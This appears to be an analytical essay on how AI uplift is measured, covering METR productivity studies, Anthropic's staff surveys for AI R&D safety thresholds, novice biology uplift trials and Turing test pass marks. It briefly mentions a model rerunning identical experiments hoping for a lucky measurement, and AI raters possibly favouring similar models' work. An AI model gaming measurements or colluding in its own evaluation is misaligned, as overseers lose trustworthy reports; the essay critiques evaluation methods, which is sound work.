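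There are other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. They may also do different work or have overreacted to that result. The researchers looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. They could inspect public work by only two of the seven, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

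The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that the company's researchers would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months. These answers show how much people think they need the tools, but they are hypothetical and depend on the same beliefs about AI's usefulness that the survey is meant to check.

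### Alternatives to the failed control condition

METR published the results of the repeat along with several proposals for continuing to measure productivity. One was to run shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay. This would address the refusals most directly, because people may be more willing to work without AI for a week than for months. It would also show how much the pay cut had contributed to the refusals. But a short experiment can't easily cover long projects, where agents may save the most time.

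Researchers could instead assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would give people less reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who depend on AI would be even less willing to join. The study would also need many more participants, because differences between developers would no longer cancel out.

If researchers set the tasks themselves, as Google did, participants can't choose ones that suit AI. But set tasks are less realistic, because they leave out developers' knowledge of their own projects. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests paying people to do fixed tasks only with AI and comparing their times with estimates for an unaided person. The paper puts the cost at around $10,000 for each new model, but the saving depends on estimating the unaided times instead of measuring them.

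Records of ordinary work also don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate those times from 5,305 coding sessions by seven METR employees. The employees appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI, which METR treats as a soft upper bound. METR had only 34 human estimates to compare with the model's, which were typically within a factor of two or three of them. An error of that size could erase the smallest apparent gain. Epoch AI, a research institute that also used language models to estimate times without AI, calls its own result an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less, or built something different.

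METR also plans to keep testing what AI agents can do alone. These tests avoid the problem of reluctant participants, but they don't measure how much a person gains from working with an agent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tests are also becoming less informative and that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

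METR has since tried the fixed-task approach in a pilot study, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The note is preliminary and does not necessarily represent METR's views.

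Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which avoids the main reason for refusing. But the result only shows how much better the newer model was than the older one on this task:

speed-up over no AI = speed-up over the older model × the older model's speed-up over no AI

The pilot estimates the first factor on the right-hand side. Estimating the second still requires having people work without AI, or assuming how they would have performed without it.

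METR has also examined how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Because the baseline was an earlier period, METR had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than from other changes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check that judgement.

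## A staff survey used to judge a safety threshold

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also asks its staff how much AI helps them. In February 2026, it used their answers to decide whether a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a safety threshold. The worry is that a model able to do AI research on its own could speed up AI development so much that safety checks can't keep up.

At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, said that a model crossed the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. A model that crossed it needed a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic also had to explain what harm such a model could do by pursuing its own goals, and how the company had reduced that risk.

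Anthropic had hoped to use short research tasks to show that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, since a model that fails them can't do a researcher's whole job. But Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Passing doesn't show that a model can do the whole job, so the tasks couldn't settle whether Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the decision rested primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff.

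### How five yeses became none

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work). Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the last five and reports that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In the published result, none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could become a replacement in that time.

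Anthropic had a reason to follow up with the five people who said yes, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But people who answered "unlikely" may have been inconsistent too, and Anthropic didn't follow up with them. A follow-up limited to people who said yes can only lower the count. If one person in five changed their answer when asked again, whatever it was, following up with everyone would raise the count from five to about six, while following up with only the five would lower it to four.

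The survey was also the main evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which METR reviewed. METR (2026) objected that one of the five never directly answered the question again, and that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if Anthropic is right about that, the survey found 15 noes and one unknown.

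METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies a more serious problem with the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommends adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

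The wording may also have discouraged yes answers. The survey was introduced as a main input to the decision on the threshold, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considers the wording, the small sample and the follow-up conversations minor issues. It has no reason to think the follow-up put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

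Anthropic also didn't set a pass mark in advance. It expected a model at the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all research areas, but didn't say how many. The original five out of 16 might not have changed the decision, so it is hard to know what result would have changed it.

### What staff said about their productivity

The same people estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. A 100% gain means twice as much work. The mean depends heavily on the highest answer. If all 16 gave an estimate and only one claimed 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%.

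Anthropic calls these estimates more modest than those in earlier surveys, which focused on heavy users. The median may not have changed, though. Hjalmar Wijk wrote, in comments that wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong, that heavy users' estimates for the previous model, Opus 4.5, had a median of twofold and a mean of over threefold. He suspected those numbers were inflated.

METR is sceptical of such estimates because the developers in its first experiment thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. It also doubts answers to the replacement question, because people who misjudge how much a tool helps them today may be even worse at judging what it could do with three months of engineering, especially if they have hardly used it.

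METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests of the model and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it removed nothing. The survey mattered less in practice than it might have, because Anthropic chose to publish the kind of report on the model's potential for sabotage that crossing the threshold would have required.

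### A more capable model and a new threshold

Anthropic had changed the threshold by the time it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. To reach it, a model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for instance by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports another staff survey, of 18 people. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up would lower these numbers again, but didn't do one.

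| Survey | People | Already a replacement | Possible within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, first answers | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, after follow-up | 16 | 0 | 0, with one person not answering directly |
| Mythos Preview, no follow-up | 18 | 1 | 4 |

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a striking leap over Opus 4.6, but the first answers to the two surveys were almost the same, with about five yeses for each model. The question therefore isn't much help in telling the models apart. However, the groups were too small to rule out a real change, and they may have contained different people.

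Anthropic no longer relied mainly on the survey. Its main reason for judging that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold was that staff used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. This was the judgement of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees and observed their work. Anthropic calls the judgement informed but concedes that its basis is hard to show to outsiders.

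Anthropic published some examples of the model's failures. In one, the model had finished optimising a program but ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement. These examples show real weaknesses, but Anthropic picked them to illustrate its conclusion, and there is no comparable list of mistakes by entry-level researchers.

Anthropic also combined many benchmarks into one score and found that its models' scores had recently been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the two periods. This looks close to or above the new threshold. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to human research, partly because the people responsible told interviewers that AI had not helped them significantly. So although the acceleration was measured, the claim that AI didn't cause it again depends on staff reports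 of how much AI helped. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail, which it considers too sensitive to publish.

### What a fourfold gain would imply

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The average answer was about fourfold. The company took this seriously but estimated that such a gain would less than double overall AI progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster staff don't create. Anthropic thought that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

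Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both numbers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes a fourfold gain to mean that AI is as useful as having every technical employee work four hours in each hour, without AI. It then estimates the effect on progress as follows, assuming that computing power stays the same:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × (speed-up of staff)^0.55 + ⅓

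The exponent reflects how computing power limits research. The final third is progress from training larger models, which faster staff don't affect. A fourfold speed-up gives 1.75 times the normal pace of progress, close to Anthropic's threshold, and a 5.3-fold speed-up would double the normal pace. The post's author would radically shorten their AI timelines if the fourfold gain were real, but thinks the true figure is around 1.55, which by the same formula would speed up progress by about 18%.

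The exponent is a guess, and Redwood regards values from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. Putting these into its formula changes the answer considerably:

| Exponent | Progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

Anthropic's claim that doubling would take roughly a 40-fold gain implies an exponent of about 0.25, just outside Redwood's range. The disagreement about the size of the gain therefore matters a great deal if the exponent is high, but less than it seems if the exponent is low. Anthropic has not shown how it reached its number, and Redwood asks Anthropic to publish the model or have a third party review it.

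The two organisations may also mean different things by productivity. A person can be four times as fast at their current tasks without being as valuable as four people, as METR's "Cadillac tasks" show. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave the wording of a March poll of 130 research staff, probably the same survey. Respondents estimated how much output they produced compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. This excludes work that people do only because of AI, but it still concerns output on particular projects, not the company's progress.

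Anthropic adds that the true gain was probably somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It cites METR's research on developers who overestimated their gains, but still finds the general picture plausible. Redwood would rather hear from employees who have studied the different meanings of productivity than from a representative sample. That would reduce confusion, though people who think a lot about AI forecasts may also have strong expectations.

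### False alarms and false reassurance

Staff surveys can mislead a company in two directions. If staff overestimate how much faster they work with AI, the company may wrongly think that AI is about to double the pace of progress, which could lead to unnecessary safeguards or delays. If staff say the model can't replace a researcher, and the company treats this as proof that the model can't greatly accelerate research, the company will be falsely reassured.

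The second mistake is possible even when everyone answers accurately. Suppose AI does 80% of a researcher's work in no time, while the researcher still has to choose the projects and check the results. The researcher can then finish five times as much work:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of work automated) = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

This almost doubles AI progress by Redwood's formula. Yet every employee could truthfully say that the model couldn't replace a researcher, because it can't do the last 20%. METR criticised the February report on these grounds, citing the example of an AI that runs all the experiments while humans decide the direction.

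Anthropic's newer threshold covers this case by including acceleration as well as replacement. But the company still considers dramatic acceleration unlikely unless a model can replace many senior researchers or has extreme skills in areas central to AI research, which it expects would be obvious. The calculation above shows why the first condition may be too strict.

An inflated estimate of productivity doesn't correct for an overly demanding question about replacement, even if both are in the same survey. The usual advice to discount self-reported gains is sensible for a company buying software, but following it makes false reassurance more likely when the same numbers are used as a warning.

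### Later models and automated raters

For some later models, Anthropic has relied on comparisons with models it had already assessed. The *System Card* for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) concludes that Opus 4.8 doesn't advance beyond the company's most capable model. The *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026) describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than the earlier Fable 5. This approach is reasonable, but any mistake in assessing the earlier model carries over to the later one.

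In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Using models as raters avoids asking people to judge their own productivity, but the raters may favour work by similar models or miss the same errors. The index also does not measure speed, and Redwood had already warned that the share of work done by AI is hard to convert into a productivity gain.

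An earlier Anthropic experiment shows how to check such ratings for bias. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to what the researcher did 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, chosen because the researcher's next step was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time.

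The rater therefore doesn't always side with the models. But the two results show that the win rate depends mostly on which human decisions one selects. The comparison between models is more informative, since Opus 4.5, the November 2025 model, won 51% of the time on the first set.

Another check is to give the rater records with deliberately altered facts. Buck Shlegeris, quoted by Zvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, suggested this after Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review a summary of a safety assessment. If a rater approves an obviously unreasonable summary, its approval of the real one isn't evidence for it.

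Outside reviewers can also test the company's judgement. In October, METR tentatively estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, which is near the threshold of two years' progress in one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not request an outside review of the August Risk Report, although it could have, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Comparisons that could replace the survey

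Anthropic already uses control arms in biology, including in a virology trial of Mythos Preview. It could do something similar for research by randomly choosing which teams get a new model first. Staff would probably accept a few weeks with the older model more readily than a few weeks with no AI. The comparison would show only what the new model adds to the old one. Teams also share code and computing power, so the early users could affect the others' results.

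The survey could include an older model as a baseline. Staff could use each model for a week without knowing which was which, and answer the same questions about both. Hiding the names would reduce the influence of expectations, although experienced users might recognise a model from how it responds. If the older model received as many yeses as the newer one, the survey would not be measuring progress.

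Neither design shows how close a model is to a human researcher. In one outside test, for example, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished machine learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Nobody had measured how many a human would find, so the testers estimated, based on a simpler version of the task, that the work would take an experienced engineer several days to a week.

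A blinded comparison could supply the human baseline. Entry-level researchers and the model would receive the same assignments, time and computing power, and senior staff would rate the results without knowing who had produced them. The time needs to match because extra hours could account for a better result. In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap on a safety problem in a combined 800 hours, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week.

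The human results would also provide a pass mark. If the raters rejected a third of the work by actual entry-level researchers, it would make little sense to require that the model never fail. But rating finished work doesn't measure how well the model cooperates with colleagues or understands the organisation's priorities, and staff named its understanding of those priorities as one of its main weaknesses.

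The easiest way to check the survey is to test its forecasts. Each respondent predicts what a model could do within three months, so Anthropic can find out three months later whether the predictions were right. To score them, it would have to build the promised tools and decide beforehand what counts as replacing a researcher.

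## Novices in biology trials

In biology, the main worry is what non-experts could do with a model. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Scores on biology questions can't show whether a model has reached this threshold, because a novice may not know what to ask, may fail to notice a wrong answer, or may lack the manual skill to act on a right one. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, in which some novices get access to AI and others don't.

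The control arm gets the ordinary internet because anyone who wanted to misuse biology would already have it. If the control arm had no sources at all, the trial would credit AI with help that a search engine or a video could have supplied. The quantity of interest is:

uplift = success with the internet and AI − success with the internet alone

Few developers had published such trials by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other companies. Anthropic's trial had groups of eight to ten people. Participants spent up to two days writing a plan, so the trial couldn't measure practical skill.

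### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus.

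The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before being assigned to an arm. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which arm they came from. Participants did know their arm. Laboratory instruments measured most of the results, so participants' expectations alone could not produce a pass, but they could have made people try harder.

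The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI and five without it succeeded. Some pass rates in the table are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
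| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025), but this was one of several tests, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

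### What a rare pass can hide

The finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a benefit from AI, because only nine people completed the core tasks. With five completions in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13, or about 2.6 times the control rate, for a significant result on the trial's own test. Ten completions in the AI arm, an apparent doubling of the success rate, would still have been reported as "no significant difference".

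The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. It runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI reducing completions by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling them.

The researchers had expected more passes. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while outside experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The next table shows roughly how many people each arm would need for an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test, based on a standard approximation.

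| Pass rate without AI | If AI doubles the rate | If AI multiplies it by 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 4,500 |
| 6.6% | 250 | 1,300 |
| 20% | 60 | 350 |
| 40% | 16 | 120 |

Even with a pass mark that few people reach, 77 participants would have been plenty to detect a very large effect, such as AI enabling half of the novices to finish. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices like these into competent virologists within eight weeks, but it could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate.

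The pass rate also depends on where researchers set the pass mark. After their trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the materials they had supplied made the original too hard to reach. They did not yet know who had been in which arm, so they couldn't have chosen a mark that favoured either.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that few or no people in the control arm should be able to finish the task. If most of them can, AI can't improve the results much. In the larger trial, 77.6% of the control arm passed the pipetting task, so even a 100% pass rate with AI would have been only 1.29 times as high. But a hard task helps only if AI makes it much easier, because a trial in which almost everyone fails in both arms provides little information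 about smaller effects.

The paper's own pilot had ten participants, all staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the control group wasn't limited to the internet. The paper reports that three of the five controls had finished after two attempts, but its account of the separate attempts adds up to two, which would lower the pass rate from 60% to 40%.

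### Progress short of a pass

Researchers can get more information from the same participants by recording how far each one gets. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI arm than in the control arm. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through the whole task. In a model of how far people got in each task, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

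People with AI also succeeded at cell culture sooner. Over about 53 days, they went an average of 33 days without a success, compared with 39 days for people without AI. These averages count people who never succeeded as having waited until the end.

After seeing how few people had passed, the researchers also combined the pass/fail results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true ratio is above 1. Their model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the estimate for each task also depends on the results of the others. This is why the estimated ratio for the core sequence is 1.32, even though the observed ratio was 0.79.

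This borrowing makes sense if AI helps to a similar degree with most laboratory work. Cloning may be an exception, because it was the only task that fewer people passed with AI, and the models often gave incorrect answers in the participants' chat records. Since nobody could complete the core sequence without cloning, the observed 0.79 may reflect a real weakness of those models as well as chance. The 1.4 estimate is a reasonable best guess that AI helped modestly, but it doesn't establish that AI helped at all.

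### What participants thought of the AI

Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot.

The developers in METR's first experiment still believed AI was helpful even though their work had taken longer. The novices grew more sceptical, even though the results lean towards a small benefit. Their doubts may have come from the cloning task, where the AI's mistakes held them up. These two trials suggest that users can overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps them.

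People who used the chatbots more weren't significantly more successful at cell culture. The chatbots could still have helped, because participants who run into trouble may ask more questions. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a large association.

### Larger gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on questions and computer-based problems, using models from about the same period. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The obvious explanation for the contrast with the laboratory trial is that a chatbot can supply an answer but can't do the manual work for the novice.

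However, the two ratios aren't directly comparable. The paper describes a roughly fourfold gain on one test as its most extreme case, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 4.16. The 4.16 figure may be a ratio of odds rather than scores.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues say the novices had ample time. If the novices spent longer on the same questions, the baseline was not matched. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the fourfold figure may understate what a more skilled user could get from the same models.

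### A protocol scored by its failures

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026. The closest evidence on newer models is a written test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its participants were biologists with PhD-level training rather than novices, though they had no expertise in biological weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure, and graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

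| Group | Size | Average critical failures | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | Not stated in the text | Not stated |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 | Not applicable |
| Opus 4.5, earlier trial | 10 people | 5.6 | 4 |
| Internet only, earlier trial | 11 people | Not stated in the text | 4 |

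Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. No participant wrote a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. If Anthropic had counted only complete protocols, every group would have scored zero. Counting critical failures instead avoided the problem Hong and colleagues had with their main outcome.

Still, the newer model might not have produced a better result in their laboratory. Anthropic warns that a large gap remains between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out. The biologists also knew far more than the novices, which could have helped them spot the model's errors or left them with less to gain from it.

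In a second Mythos trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. The card describes no control arm. Expert graders judged how much the model had contributed and compared the results with those for earlier models. Although graders can judge whether a plan would work, they can't observe what the biologists would have written without AI.

### Were the controls from the same trial?

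The system card doesn't report when the six internet-only participants took part, how Anthropic recruited them, or whether it assigned people to groups at random. It describes the Opus 4.5 trial as earlier and mentions that trial's own control group, which suggests that the six controls did not come from that trial. But they could have taken part with the Opus 4.6 group, with the Mythos group, or separately.

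Reusing an old control group saves money, and it may be the only option when a company has only a few weeks to test a model. The risk is that the old and new groups differ in more than their access to the model. The later group may include people who are better at biology, have a different deadline or find more useful material online. Graders may also become stricter or more lenient.

The group using Opus 4.5 made fewer critical failures than the group using the newer Opus 4.6 (5.6 against 6.6). The Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, which could explain the difference, but with ten people in each group it could also be due to chance. Differences between groups, whether from chance or from the conditions of the trial, can therefore have a larger effect than the improvement from one model to the next. If Anthropic had compared the Mythos group with controls from another trial, part of the apparent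 uplift could have come from such differences.

When a trial must last several months, researchers can reduce this risk by recruiting a few new controls each time they test a new model. If the new controls score about the same as the old ones, combining them is more defensible, although a handful of people is too few to detect a small change.

### How an uplift threshold moves

A developer could define dangerous uplift as a ratio, for instance by calling a model dangerous if the group using it scores at least twice as high as the control group. The AI group would then have to score 40% if the control group scores 20%, and 80% if the control group scores 40%. If the control group scores above 50%, no model can cross the threshold. An easier task or more capable controls could therefore make a model look safer.

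When the control arm's completion rate is close to zero, the ratio of the AI arm's rate to the control arm's depends heavily on chance. In the laboratory trial, four people with AI and five people in the control arm completed the core tasks, giving a ratio of 0.79. If the AI arm had performed the same but only two people in the control arm had finished, the ratio would have been about 2.0. If only one had finished, it would have been about 3.9.

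The size of the difference between groups also depends on whether one counts failures or successes. In the Mythos trial, people with Opus 4.6 averaged 1.5 times as many critical failures as people with Mythos Preview. But people with Mythos Preview got an average of 13.7 critical points right, only 1.2 times the average of 11.4 for people with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic used an absolute pass mark for this trial. It would have considered the result notable if people with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, but they averaged 4.3, well above that limit. The mark doesn't depend on the control arm's score, so it is useful for judging whether people with the model can write a nearly workable protocol, but measuring uplift requires a comparison with the control arm. Very capable biologists might reach the mark without AI, while a group whose average fell from 12 failures to 6 with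 the model would miss it.

A group of 12 could also average 4.3 failures even if one member wrote a flawless protocol. No one did here, but when the danger could come from a single person, the best result matters as well as the mean.

### When the control arm has AI too

Search engines now display AI-written summaries, so an "internet only" control group can see AI output unless researchers block it. Hong and colleagues blocked known AI tools, including search summaries, on the devices and the network. They also banned messaging apps, kept the two arms in separate rooms and told participants not to study the tasks at home. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the summaries. The researchers couldn't rule out the use of other chatbots, but most participants on the written tasks were hourly staff who had no bonus to gain by cheating.

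If people in the control arm use AI and benefit as much as the AI arm does, the measured difference shrinks:

measured difference = (1 − share of controls who use AI) × true difference

Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% with it. If 30% of the control arm secretly uses AI, 13% of that arm will succeed. The measured difference falls from 10 percentage points to 7, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5.

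In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 controls admitted using AI at least once, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four didn't change any conclusion. Even if all eleven had used AI as much as the AI arm did, the measured difference between the arms would be only about a seventh smaller than the true one. Some controls may have concealed their AI use because it was against the rules, but this could explain the main result only if a great many had done so.

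A different objection is that a control arm without any AI no longer resembles ordinary life. For someone who already uses chatbots, the practical question is what a new model adds to the old ones. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 addresses that question. It also avoids asking people to work without AI, which many of METR's developers refused to do.

But a baseline that advances with each model can hide a gradual increase in danger. If each of five successive models improves novices' success by a factor of 1.4 over the previous one, none doubles it, but together they raise it more than fivefold. Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring biological uplift against the tools available in 2023. That control arm will become harder to recreate as AI becomes harder to remove from the internet, and researchers may need to give participants a fixed collection of older web pages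 instead.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its main checklist is for benchmarks, but much of it also applies to trials with human participants. Under the standard, developers should state in advance which results would show that a model does or doesn't have a dangerous capability, and they should report the uncertainty in their results. They should also describe how they recruited the human baseline participants, how those participants performed and how their test differed from the AI's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another comparison.

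The standard covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a company could follow it perfectly while describing a trial with only six controls. The standard's advantage is that readers could see this weakness.

By these criteria, Anthropic's account of the virology trial is incomplete. It gives the group sizes, the working time and the pass mark, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic recruited the controls or kept AI out of their search results, and the text omits their average score. An account of a trial also needs to give the dates on which each group took part, so that readers can tell whether the controls were concurrent. Dates matter less for a benchmark.

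Some details of biological tests are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show these to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from it. The control group's average score and the dates of the trial probably do not need to be withheld.

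## Turing tests and their pass marks

The outcome of a Turing test is a judge's impression, whereas the biology trials used laboratory instruments and expert graders to determine who had passed. The judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and decides which are people and which are machines. Whether a machine passes depends on how many judges it has to fool, and researchers have used several pass marks.

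Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

The original game works much like a matched baseline, because a person attempts a similar deception under the same rules. The machine has to fool the interrogator as often as men do, so if men succeed in 30% of games, the machine's pass mark is 30%. In his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, Jack Copeland points out that the man-woman game is part of how the test is scored, although readers often treat it as only an illustration.

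### How a prediction became a 30% rule

Later in the paper, Turing made a separate prediction that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Some people have turned this into a pass mark, requiring the machine to fool interrogators at least 30% of the time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as one of three rival ways to score the game, along with Turing's comparison with the man-woman game and a rule that the machine must do better than chance at convincing the interrogator.

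Turing's forecast that by about 2000 the average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time isn't necessarily a good pass mark. An interrogator who guesses will be right half the time, so one who is right 70% of the time can still tell people from machines fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the empirical question of whether machines have reached the 70% level from the conceptual question of whether reaching it would show any intelligence.

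### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman, which imitates a 13-year-old boy, won a contest at the Royal Society in London. The organisers announced in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that it was the first program ever to pass the Turing test. They counted a program as passing if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. Thirty judges tested each of five programs, and Eugene convinced 10 of the judges (33%), according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*.

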